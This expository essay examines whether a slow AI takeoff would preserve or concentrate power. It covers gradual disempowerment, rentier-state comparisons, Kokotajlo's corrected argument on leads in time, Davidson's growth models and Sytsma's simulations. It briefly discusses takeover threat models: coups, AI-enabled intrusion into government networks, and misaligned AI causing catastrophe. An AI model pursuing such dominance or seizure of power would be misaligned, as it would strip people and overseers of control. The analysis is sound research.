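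In the same essay, they point out that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. A small group that used AI to break into government networks would not need to persuade hospitals to buy it or companies to retrain their staff. Slow adoption limits the power that developers can gain through the economy, but it offers much less protection against someone willing to use force or break the law.

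### Whether "preserves" is too strong a word

Gradual change gives leaders time to adapt, but it also gives challengers time to overtake them. According to Qiu, Anthropic moved ahead of OpenAI on some measures of business spending on AI in 2026. Several such reversals could happen in a ten-year takeoff. Even if the companies and countries at the top changed completely, power might remain divided among a similar number of them, which would still be a kind of balance.

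The existing balance is also very unequal. Most people live in countries without free and fair elections, and gradual progress would give their rulers time to adopt AI too. Narayanan and Kapoor say that risks such as inequality, mass surveillance and concentration of power become more important if AI is a normal technology, because people and organisations will use it to pursue their existing interests. Christiano expects the most powerful coalition after a gradual takeoff to look much like today's world economy, but with greater wage inequality and a smaller share of income going to workers.

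People also may not use the extra time to protect their position. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected a slow takeoff to make the dangers of AI obvious, perhaps creating as much public support for safety work as there is for work on climate change. But people may get used to each small change and dismiss warnings about the next one, particularly if the earlier changes did no obvious harm. If a government agency replaced 5% of its remaining staff with AI every year, each round of cuts might be too small to provoke a strike, yet more than half of the original staff would be gone after 14 years. Replacing half of them in one month would be much easier to notice and oppose.

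### Evidence for and against

The time rivals take to match the leading developers is the most direct test of Christiano's view. The view would gain support if rivals kept matching new capabilities within months and the delay shrank as progress accelerated. A constant delay would be weaker evidence, since the same delay gives the leader a larger advantage when progress is faster. The view would also look weaker if developers began withholding their best models for long periods, since that would suggest that hoarding had become more profitable than trade.

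The best evidence of whether established firms are keeping their power as AI improves would be who keeps the profits. Falling prices for access to models would suggest that they are, as would customers being able to move their data and AI agents easily to another supplier. If AI developers instead kept high margins despite ample computing capacity, or took customers from the banks, insurers and law firms that buy their software, power would be shifting to the developers even without a sudden jump in capabilities.

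Testing Narayanan and Kapoor's argument requires better measures of adoption than user numbers or spending. These include how many hours people spend using AI, which decisions they leave to it, and how long organisations take to rearrange their work around a new capability. If large organisations began to rearrange their work within months, in regulated industries as well as in software, the slow pace of institutions would no longer be a good reason to expect the existing balance to last.

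## The case that gradual progress also concentrates power

Even if rival developers stay level throughout a slow takeoff, ordinary people could lose most of their influence. Suppose five companies sell equally good AI, every government and large firm buys it, and over ten years machines take over most paid work. No developer has pulled ahead and nobody has staged a coup. But governments and firms can now manage without most of their citizens and employees, so they have much less reason to give those people what they ask for.

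On this view, power concentrates whether takeoff is fast or slow. In a fast takeoff, one group gets so far ahead that it no longer needs anyone else's cooperation, while in a slow one, many groups stop needing it at about the same time. Competition between those groups might even make things worse, because a state that spends heavily on citizens who produce nothing has less to spend on computers and weapons than a rival that neglects its citizens.

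The argument's premise is that people have political power largely because states and employers depend on them. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, put it this way in a January 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed."

### Why rulers have shared power

States have existed for about 5,000 years, and until the last two centuries nearly all of them were dictatorships. In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) explains the shift toward democracy with a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. They argue that elites accept democracy when they have little to fear from letting people vote and a lot to fear from refusing.

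Before industrialisation, the rich mostly owned land, and poor farmers could gain a great deal by voting to divide it up. A car factory is harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Industrialists also benefited from some things voters wanted, such as schools, which gave them better workers. Meanwhile, refusing reform became more dangerous because workers had moved to cities, where they could easily form crowds, and governments were arming huge numbers of them to fight wars.

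Automation would reverse much of this. Strikes and draft resistance would lose their force, and educating the public would no longer make factory owners richer. Owners would also have more to lose from democracy, since a large population living on welfare payments might vote for far more redistribution than workers do today. Garfinkel would bet that democracy will recede, but over centuries, and warns that such theories are very hard to confirm. The long record of dictatorship is also weak evidence about the future, because nearly all of those states were poor and agricultural.

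*Tearing at the Seams?*, a literature review by von Knebel (2026), supports parts of this account. Most European laws granting universal suffrage came around the time of major wars, when governments needed soldiers and taxes and offered the vote in return. Employers' growing need for educated workers probably helped too. Von Knebel doubts that elites' fear of their own people was the main cause, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. But gun ownership is a poor measure of the danger of revolt, and the review leaves out democracies created by revolution. It also cites research describing reform in Britain, France, Sweden and Germany as an attempt to prevent unrest.

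AI could weaken rulers' main reason for sharing power, whichever it was. If they shared it because they needed soldiers and skilled workers, AI would let them manage with fewer of both. If they feared revolt, AI would give them better surveillance and automated police. The argument would fail only if democracy now depends mainly on something else, such as people's belief that democracy is right.

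### Three versions of the argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest version of the case. It distinguishes two things that keep institutions working in people's interest. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other is the institutions' dependence on people. A state that lives on its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than elections, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it. In South Korea and Taiwan, for example, autocratic governments needed an educated population, and their investment in education helped bring about democracy two generations later.

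"Gradual Disempowerment" predicts that people will lose influence over the economy, culture and the state together, because power in one brings power in the others. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the money lobbying for laws that let it replace more. Solving one problem can make another worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a basic income, people can still buy food, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

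Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable and may even get richer, but their share of control keeps shrinking. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Even executives and politicians might eventually approve decisions that AI systems have in effect already made.

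Davidson disputes that last step in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that the convincing versions of the story involve either misaligned AI or a few people gaining power over everyone else. He guesses that gradual disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. But the disagreement is mostly about whether anyone would still be in charge, since most people would lose their influence either way.

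Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect people to stay in charge, at least for a while, and the winners to be states, AI companies, and the owners of things AI needs, such as land, energy and chips. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can threaten an organisation's hold on power by voting or revolting. Labour-replacing AI would remove the first reason and weaken the second. For example, a government that no longer needed skilled workers would have little financial reason to pay for schools, even though many parents would still want a human teacher for their children.

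Laine had already published a related essay under a pen name, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (L Rudolf L, 2024). Its concern is less poverty than whether anyone could still rise from the bottom. Today, talent is surprisingly hard to buy. Jeff Bezos started the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk started SpaceX, and it had much more money for most of its history, but SpaceX left it far behind. Investors struggle to recognise talented people, many of whom care more about their own projects than about pay. AI workers would have no such attachments, and anyone with enough computing power could copy the best of them.

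Outsiders would then lose most of their usual ways of gaining power. An investment fund could run hundreds of start-ups with AI and would no longer need to back unknown founders. AI would do the best science, and the sheer number of machine-written ideas would make it harder for human thinkers to become influential. L Rudolf L expects politics to change least, because people will probably want human politicians and politicians make the rules. In the best case, society would resemble a richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but almost nobody can change their position. In a worse case, the people who owned the most when AI replaced labour would become a permanent aristocracy.

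This prediction is less certain than the claim that labour would lose its value. Cheap AI workers would also let outsiders start companies without raising money to hire staff. The most valuable assets might change too. If electricity or building permits became the main limit on growth, their owners could overtake people who had grown rich from software. But someone who owned none of these assets would still have little to bargain with.

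### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine named their argument after the resource curse, the idea that countries rich in oil or minerals tend to do worse than others. The economist Krugman calls it "familiar though controversial". The political version is about rentier states, whose governments live mainly on income from a resource. These governments need less tax from citizens, who in turn take less part in politics. The governments can also use the resource income to keep elites and the army loyal.

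Oil provides about 75% of government revenue in Saudi Arabia. In 2022, corporate taxes provided only 11.5% in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether governments come to rely on taxes from AI companies as heavily as rentier states rely on resources.

Oil states vary widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea it fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor. Eibl and Hertog think rulers share resource wealth when they fear revolt, as several Gulf monarchs did.

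Resource wealth can raise living standards without changing who holds power, and the same could happen with wealth from AI. Omanis, for example, became much healthier without gaining the power to remove their sultan. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's health gains.

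Norway is the best-known exception. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) cites it as a democracy where most citizens plausibly benefit from resource wealth. Norway was already a stable democracy with capable officials, working courts and an active press when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that relatively democratic states avoided this decline.

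So today's strongest democracies may have less to fear from AI wealth than other countries do. But they are a small minority, and Norway is a limited test. Oil provides only about 30% of its government's revenue, and the country still needs Norwegians to teach, build, pay taxes and serve in the army. No country has yet had a government that could do without its people, and Norway's institutions have only had to cope with one that depends on them somewhat less.

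AI could concentrate power more than oil does in some ways and less in others. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries and educate people to work in them, whereas AI will probably keep improving. Oil also can't replace soldiers or tax collectors, as AI might. But an oil field keeps producing whatever other countries do, while an AI model can lose most of its value when a competitor releases a better one. Competition could therefore keep AI companies from earning easy income like that of oil states, though it would not make workers any more necessary.

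### What people would still have

People without jobs could still vote, and retired people show how much influence that can give them. Vlandas, in *Aging advanced capitalist democracies*, argues that older voters push governments to put protecting pensions ahead of policies that would do more for economic growth. A response in The Political Quarterly finds the evidence that older voters dominate in this way in Britain "rather mixed", but British governments plainly care what pensioners think.

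Retired people, however, live among workers. A government that cancelled elections would anger people whose labour and taxes it needs, as well as pensioners. If nearly everyone were in a pensioner's position, elections would lose that protection. They would depend on judges, officials and soldiers continuing to enforce the results, and AI may replace many of those people too.

People may also fail to use their votes to protect themselves. According to *What is Work For?* (2026), people whose jobs are exposed to automation have tended to support right-wing populist parties, many of which oppose broader welfare payments. Duvenaud expects people living on a basic income might become full-time activists, because persuading the government to pay their group more would be their only way to get ahead. This would make politics less stable and give governments a reason to limit public participation.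 *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) presents a more hopeful possibility. Self-government has always suffered from a shortage of free time, so people without jobs could take a larger part in it, but only if institutions gave them a real role.

Legal rights could last a long time, since courts protect many people who do no paid work. But people would depend on those rights more than they do now. A worker who loses their savings can earn more, but one change in the law could take everything from someone who lives on investments or state payments. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI could make laws too complicated for people to understand without its help.

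Shares are one of the more durable forms of protection because they would keep paying dividends whether or not their owners could work. If everyone had substantial holdings in the companies that used AI, they could lose their wages and still have a strong economic position, but most people own very little. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, warn that people who enter the transition with few savings might be unable to support themselves afterwards. Large fortunes also tend to grow faster than small ones. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, cites the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010, partly because they could hire better managers. AI advisers might narrow that gap if small investors could use ones as good as those available to large investors.

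Capable AI could also help people in politics. It could warn them that a proposed law would weaken their rights, or help them organise against it. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope. But he doubts that governments would let everyone use AI that was good at organising protests, and thinks they might keep the best systems for themselves while citizens got "hobbled civilian versions". Good advice might also not be enough. People can see a war coming and still fail to prevent it, because each country is afraid to disarm first.

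All four of these protections depend on the government. Shares need it to enforce property rights, and the value of the other three depends directly on what it allows people to say or do. Someone with all four would be much safer than someone with only one, but a government that no longer needed its people would lose less by weakening any of these protections than it would today.

### Whether people would resist

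In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that scenarios like that of Kulveit and colleagues portray the public as far too passive. Jedlička says these scenarios include plenty of feedback that worsens the problem but almost none that would slow it. People have often fought back when technology threatened their livelihoods. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s.

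Resistance to AI has already included strikes, hunger strikes and attempts to corrupt training data. Jedlička thinks it could grow, because many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals who may be better at organising than the Luddites. Society might split between people who depend on the AI industry for their income and people who have lost work because of it. Fear of superintelligence could even cause a political upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", before anyone builds it. Governments might then restrict AI so heavily that superintelligence never arrives.

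Countries would probably follow different paths. Jedlička expects the European Union's employment protections and welfare systems to soften the effects of job losses, while the Chinese Communist Party could control the technology and public discussion of it. Boix, a political scientist at Princeton, warns that poorer countries may lose manufacturing to automated factories in rich countries, and with it some of the economic conditions that support democracy.

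The criticism is right that a smooth, worldwide decline is only one possibility, but it does less damage to the underlying argument, because people who fight back can still lose. The Luddites failed to stop the power loom, and Jedlička acknowledges that such revolts often had only a short-lived direct impact. A government that crushed a revolt might end up stronger, and Jedlička accepts that this could delay change for decades or settle a society's course permanently.

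Kulveit and colleagues ask why people would not notice the problem and stop it. Part of their answer is competition. A country that banned automation might preserve its workers' influence but fall behind countries that did not, and its leaders might decide the risk was too great. They also expect AI to help governments predict protests and shut them down. That reply is strongest late in a takeoff, because in the first few years a strike would still stop production and police officers could still refuse to break it up.

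Duvenaud doesn't expect the decline to be smooth either. In the interview, he compares humanity's future to the fate of European kings, who once had real power and ended up as figureheads. But kings rarely gave up that power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II fled England in 1688. The comparison fits Jedlička's prediction of open conflict at least as well as it fits a gradual loss of control.

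### Whether a slow takeoff gives people enough time

Several parts of the argument need years to happen, and people would keep some of their influence while they did.

| Change | Why it takes years | What people can still do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Machines replace most workers | Firms have to reorganise, and robots take time to build | Strike, or refuse to train the systems replacing them |
| Governments come to rely on AI profits for revenue | Wages remain a large source of tax until most jobs are gone | Vote and bargain as taxpayers |
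| Armies and police automate | Weapons need testing, factories and training | Refuse unlawful orders |
| Education declines | Children spend more than a decade at school | Organise, using skills they already have |

This time is much more useful when the pace is slow. If machines take over ten percentage points of all work each year, people still do half of it after five years, and most democracies will have held a national election by then. If machines take over fifty points a year, people do only half the work after one year, possibly without an election in between. Davidson considers gradual disempowerment easier to deal with than a coup because people can respond to problems as they appear, while the danger of a coup may become obvious only when it is too late.

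But people may feel little need to respond while they still have the most influence. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first as AI makes the remaining workers more productive, then collapse before machines can do everything. Voters might be doing well for most of the period when a strike could still succeed. By the time their pay fell, employers and governments would need them much less.

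This is why *Position* argues for taxing AI before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. Laws that gave every citizen shares in AI companies, or stopped a government from automating its army without independent oversight, would also be easier to pass early. They would have to be hard to repeal, since the people they protected might be unable to get them passed again. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, treats the breakdown of democracy as a "tail risk", an unlikely but very serious outcome. Even a modest chance of this would be a good reason to pass such laws while they can still attract enough support.

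A slow takeoff could also end in a sudden seizure of power. Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is that people gradually lose their connection to the state, perhaps until much of the military is automated, and then someone stages a coup or takes over in an unexpected way. In that case, gradual automation would already have replaced the workers, officials and soldiers who could have stopped it.

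## Whether a lead grows or shrinks as progress speeds up

Many gradualists expect rivals to keep up with the leading AI developer if the takeoff lasts several years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in 2019 that one project could still get far enough ahead to dominate the world. In January 2021 he withdrew a key step because it confused two ways of measuring a lead. The correction makes a single winner look less likely in a slow takeoff, but only if most of the leader's progress comes from ideas everyone else can use too.

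### A faster industrial revolution

Kokotajlo's essay for AI Impacts started from Christiano's forecast that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo argued that during the past 300 years, a country 30 years ahead of all others could often have conquered them. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. Kokotajlo guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the entire world of 1910.

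If progress were ten times as fast, three years would bring as much change as 30 years did before. At 100 times the speed, the same change would take less than four months. Leads of that length are common. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union built an atomic bomb four years after the United States did.

Kokotajlo expected that the leader could keep such a lead, because leaks and spying depend on people, who would not become ten times faster just because research did. Outside money could also support a secretive project for perhaps five years, since DeepMind was then losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. He put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

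Kokotajlo argued that a project could extend its lead even if it couldn't invent more than the rest of the world combined, because it could use everyone else's published ideas as well as its own. If the world has published 1,000 ideas, and the leader has 100 secret ones while the runner-up has 50, the leader can use 1,100 ideas and the runner-up 1,050. The leader then makes discoveries slightly faster and the gap grows, even though its secrets make up less than a tenth of the ideas it can use.

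### Leads in ideas and leads in time

This reasoning is sound, but it shows only that the leader's hoard of ideas would grow. Kokotajlo had assumed that a project three years ahead at the start would probably still be three years ahead once everyone was moving much faster. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo's 2021 retraction, explains why that doesn't follow.

A lead can be measured in ideas, by the number of private discoveries the leader has and the follower lacks, or in time, by how long the follower needs to reach the leader's present position. Suppose two projects keep everything secret and double their stock of ideas every year, and one is a year ahead.

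| Year | Leader's ideas | Follower's ideas | Lead in ideas | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 year |
| 3 | 16,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 1 year |
| 6 | 128,000 | 64,000 | 64,000 | 1 year |

The lead in ideas grows 64-fold in six years, while the lead in time stays the same. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first.

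*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a common belief that once AI does AI research, any gap in capabilities "could only grow over time". In this example, that holds for the lead in ideas but not for the lead in time.

The leader does worse when most progress is public. If it has 500 secret ideas and the rest of the world publishes 1,000 a year, a follower that relies entirely on published work needs half a year to gain 500 more. If the world publishes 10,000 a year and the leader has the same 500 secrets, the follower needs only 18 days. The leader would then need 5,000 secret ideas to stay half a year ahead.

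The leading project would also keep adding private ideas, though probably not quickly enough to maintain its lead, because both projects would draw most of their progress from public research. In Kokotajlo's example, a project makes 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the rest from public sources. At the faster pace, it would gain about 1,100 private ideas in a year, on top of the original 500. It would then be about two months ahead, even if the follower had discovered nothing itself.

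The same numbers show the error in the 2019 argument. A 30-year lead at 1,000 ideas a year is worth 30,000 ideas, as is a three-year lead at 10,000 a year. But a project that was three years ahead at the old pace is only 3,000 ideas ahead, so it needs a lead ten times as large before it can dominate anyone. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a slow takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century.

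A reader of the retraction asked whether dominance might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo thought this was possible and would make a better model. A leader with 500 secrets would then be no worse off when progress sped up, but it would be no closer to 30,000 either. Time would still matter because the leader has to use its advantage before rivals catch up, and eighteen days is not long to build a weapon or refit a factory, however good the design.

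### When secrecy could protect a lead

Kokotajlo's correction is weakest when one developer does a large share of the research. He thought that a company responsible for 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. The retraction gives no calculation for this figure, but some threshold makes sense because rivals gain less from faster progress when the leader makes more of that progress in private.

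Secrets might also become easier to keep. If discoveries came ten times as fast but leaks were no more frequent than today, a project could accumulate many more secrets before anyone stole them. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader and thought it made dominance more likely than in earlier periods, but was unsure whether it would offset the general speed-up.

Leads measured in time might stop shrinking if every developer kept its work secret, since followers would have few public ideas to use. But progress would probably be slower too. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several imagined research networks. In one, rival blocs spend more on research but share little of it. They reach AGI before any other network, after about nine years, but take another 4.4 years to reach superintelligence. A more open network gets from AGI to superintelligence faster, despite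 doing less research. Secrecy might therefore protect a leader from its rivals while giving governments and the public more time to respond.

Bostrom's point about short takeoffs was that a shrinking lead can still be long enough if the takeoff ends before the follower catches up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower that advances through its own research and through knowledge that spreads from the leader. It concludes that the spread of knowledge determines how long the follower takes to catch up, and that faster progress preserves the lead.

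### How a larger economy could pull away

A country whose lead in time stays the same can still end up with a much larger economy than its rivals, Davidson argues in a 2025 piece for Forethought. Today, a country that produces more doesn't automatically get more workers. After AGI, it could use its extra output to build computers and robots, which would do more work and produce still more output. Its growth rate would then rise as its economy got bigger, which Davidson calls superexponential growth.

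A simple equation for this is:

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k measures how strongly output feeds back into growth. The growth rate equals k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If k is 0.02, a country that starts with an output of 1.5 initially grows by 3% a year, and one that starts with 1 by 2%.

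| Year | Larger country's output | Smaller country's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 3.75 | 1.67 | 2.25 |
| 30 | 15 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 33 | 150 | 2.94 | 51 |

Most of the divergence happens in the last few years. The equation must stop holding before it gives the larger country infinite output, soon after year 33. But the ratio could become enormous before physical limits slowed growth.

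The smaller country reaches an output of 1.5 after 16 years and eight months. It stays exactly that far behind in time, just as Kokotajlo's second car stays three seconds behind. The outputs of Kokotajlo's two secretive projects also keep the same ratio, because both grow at a constant rate. But the countries' growth rates keep rising, so the same delay leads to a larger and larger ratio between their outputs. A stable lead in time is therefore much less reassuring if growth is superexponential.

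For one country to produce almost everything, world output would eventually have to double every couple of years or faster. It is uncertain whether AGI would cause such growth, and Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect it to speed up growth significantly. The equation also assumes that countries neither trade with nor copy each other, and Davidson examines what happens without those assumptions.

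### Trade and dependence on other countries

Countries that trade with each other can grow as a single, larger economy. If the United States stopped trading, the other three-quarters of the world economy could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country would therefore need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest of the world on its own.

Davidson thinks this is plausible for whichever country leads in AI. If the American share of world output rose as Britain's did during the Industrial Revolution, it would reach about 70%. A group of countries could do the same without increasing its share, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

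Even a country with most of the world's output would need things from abroad. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes machines that are essential for producing advanced chips, and replacing them would mean rediscovering years of its research. Davidson imagines that a complete break in trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A country that had produced more than half of world output would still do so. If its economy then doubled every year, its output would recover in about 19 months.

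The leader might never need to carry out this threat. Other countries would know it could manage without them, so they might accept trade terms that let it keep growing faster than they did. It could also reduce its dependence on them gradually, though it would then grow somewhat more slowly for a while.

But if a bloc outgrew everyone else, part of it could later outgrow the rest of the bloc, much as Bostrom's conspirators might turn on each other. Fear of this might stop the bloc from forming. Davidson thinks this obstacle is weaker for a country than for an alliance, because a national government can prevent part of its own economy from breaking away. Allies might still trust each other if they shared an ideology.

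### Whether followers could copy fast enough

Davidson considers copying a more serious obstacle than trade. Countries behind the frontier can grow quickly by adopting technology that others have developed, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. AI developers also reveal a lot about their work when they announce or sell it. When OpenAI published a graph showing that its o1 model did better when it used more computation to answer a question, competitors found it much easier to build similar systems.

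If the United States led in AI, it would have strong commercial reasons to let its technology spread. Its AI could design better machines, but most of the world's factories and workers would be in other countries. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to manufacturers there, and much of the new equipment, including robots, would end up abroad. Each generation of robots would then build the next one in the same places. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that were profitable for American companies.

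Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. The most likely version of this effort is an alliance that extends existing chip export controls to keep ahead of authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power might also attempt it. Davidson is unsure how well such restrictions would work, so does not predict that the leader would succeed.

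Kokotajlo thinks Davidson gives copying too much weight, because people would still do much of it at a human pace. Suppose engineers need two years to take apart a new machine and learn to make their own. If the leading country is progressing at 100 times today's rate, it will make 200 years' worth of progress at today's rate in that time, so even a working copy will be obsolete.

Davidson replied that AI would speed up copying as well as invention, and that copying should be easier because engineers start with the finished product and other clues. Kokotajlo agreed that this would hold if both countries had similar AI, but he was imagining a leader with superintelligence and followers without it. Davidson accepted that manufacturers using AI six months behind the best might be too slow during an intelligence explosion.

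Once improvements in software run out, followers might get AI nearly as good as the leader's while the leader is still building factories. Davidson thinks they could catch up if the industrial expansion still has years to go. Kokotajlo expects the software improvements and the industrial expansion to overlap, so that the leader would already control more than half of the world's useful machines by the time its rivals had comparable AI.

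Davidson calculates how fast a single company would have to build to overtake the rest of the world. The world has about $400 trillion of physical capital, such as machines, buildings and infrastructure. A company that started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. If it doubled its capital every year instead, this would take nine years, and the company would probably have lost its monopoly on the best AI by then. Davidson originally expected doubling times of about a year soon after AGI, but later came to think they could be much shorter after an explosion in software.

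A leader that got far ahead might be able to make its advantage permanent. Followers could catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology, unless the leader had already claimed the resources they needed. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the rest would have a lasting advantage. It is unclear whether one country could take so much before others responded. If each country took a share of space resources in proportion to the size of its economy, the existing inequality between them would persist but not grow.

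### A model with learning, investment and copying

Kokotajlo and Davidson both treat copying as the main force that could stop a leader from pulling away. Tobias Sytsma, an economist at RAND, modeled copying alongside several forces that would help the leader. His *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes a leader and a follower economy that differ in how good their AI is (the technology gap), how widely they use it (the deployment gap), and how much computing infrastructure they have (the hardware gap).

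Sytsma measures each gap as the logarithm of a ratio. A gap of zero means that the economies are equal, and a gap of about 0.7 means that the leader has twice as much. After the leader's initial head start has faded, the gaps change at these yearly rates:

change in technology gap = (λx × technology gap) + (β × deployment gap)

change in deployment gap = (λz × deployment gap) + (ρ × technology gap)

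change in hardware gap = (λh × hardware gap) + (μ × income gap)

β measures how much an economy learns from using AI, ρ measures how strongly better technology encourages wider use, and μ measures how much of an income advantage goes into hardware. The three λs describe how each gap would change if the other two had no effect on it. Sytsma assumes that gaps in deployment and hardware would shrink on their own, so λz and λh are negative.

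The technology gap could grow or shrink, depending on the sign of λx. If λx is negative, copying gradually closes the gap, and a value of −0.14 would halve it in about five years. If λx is positive, the gap grows because better AI speeds up the leader's research more than copying helps the follower. Sytsma counts every such case as an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo's two secretive projects would have a λx of zero, because the ratio between their stocks of ideas never changes.

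The leader can pull away even when copying works and λx is negative. One way is a deployment flywheel, in which people using AI generate data and experience that improve it, and the improvements lead more people to use it. This makes the gaps grow if:

β × ρ > λx × λz

For example, if λx and λz are −0.2 and both gaps start at 1, copying and imitation reduce each gap at a rate of 0.2 a year. If β and ρ are 0.3, learning and wider use increase each gap at a rate of 0.3, so the leader pulls away. If they are only 0.1, the follower catches up.

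A leader that runs short of computers can't expand its use of AI any faster than it can build more. This slows it down, but it may slow the follower more. The leader can spend its extra income on hardware, use the hardware to deploy more AI, and learn from that deployment how to make its AI better. Sytsma calls this a hardware moat, and it makes the gaps grow if:

β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

With λx and λh at −0.2 and μ at 0.05, β has to exceed 0.6. If the leader reinvests twice as heavily, so that μ is 0.1, β has to exceed only 0.2. A shortage of chips could therefore protect the leader, even though it would seem to limit everyone.

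Both dangers remain in this model even if financial markets are slow. If investors take years to move money into the more productive economy, incomes diverge later, but a strong flywheel still makes the leader's technology improve faster than the follower's.

### What happened in the simulations

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted three, six, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly. Each run covered 20 years. The shortest and longest head starts gave these results:

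| Head start | Investment | Runs in which the gap tends to close | Runs that reach a 100-fold income gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 39% |
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 46% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 58% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 62% |

A 100-fold gap is extreme, since a leader starting with the same income as the follower would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year to reach it in 20 years. In the runs missing from the table's last two columns, the gap was growing but had not reached that size. Many of these differences were small, and the leader's income after 20 years was on average only 1.3 times the follower's.

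In the model, a longer head start produced larger gaps but had almost no effect on how often gaps closed. This is because the strength of learning, investment and copying determines whether a gap eventually grows, while the head start only determines how big the gap is when those forces start to dominate. If real economies work this way, a government that considers only who is ahead today may overlook the relative strength of these forces, which matters more.

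Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% included an intelligence explosion. Another 80 reached it through a hardware moat, and only two through a deployment flywheel alone. Economies that deployed AI widely usually ran short of hardware, so even when a flywheel started the divergence, investment in hardware tended to sustain it.

Sytsma's summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage* reports that runs with an intelligence explosion took a median of about ten years to reach the 100-fold gap, though the fastest took only three. Runs without one took about 14.5 years. Most of these paths would therefore be slow in calendar time, giving a follower years to respond.

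### What the follower could do

Sytsma tested two responses, beginning when the leader's income reached five times the follower's. In a denial strategy, the follower tries to slow both the leader's research and its construction of hardware, for instance by restricting its supply of chips. In a containment strategy, the follower concentrates on keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, which limits how much the leader can earn and learn from using it. The strongest versions prevented a 100-fold gap in these shares of cases:

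| Strategy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | 12% | 93% |
| Containment | 1% | 19% |

When denial failed to prevent an intelligence explosion from producing a 100-fold gap, it delayed that gap by only a little over a year on average. Strong denial worked more often if the follower began it while the income gap was still small, succeeding in about a quarter of the explosion cases. Sytsma found that early action generally worked better than stronger action later, because all the gaps were still smaller and affected each other less.

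The 12% figure depends on how powerful Sytsma assumed the strategy to be. Strong denial reduces λx by 0.06, but Sytsma allowed λx to be as high as 0.5. A leader with a λx of 0.3 would still have 0.24 after the follower had done everything it could. A follower able to cut the leader off from an essential machine might reduce λx by much more, but one with a fifth of the leader's income might have trouble imposing restrictions as strong as those in the model. The 93% figure comes from only about 80 runs, so it is less certain than it looks.

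### Why the shares are not probabilities

One economy becomes 100 times as rich as its rival in 39% to 62% of these simulations, but that share depends on the range Sytsma chose for λx, so it isn't an estimate of how likely the outcome is. Sytsma drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, and more than 60% of that range is positive. A positive λx always makes the gap grow in this model, so most runs were bound to diverge.

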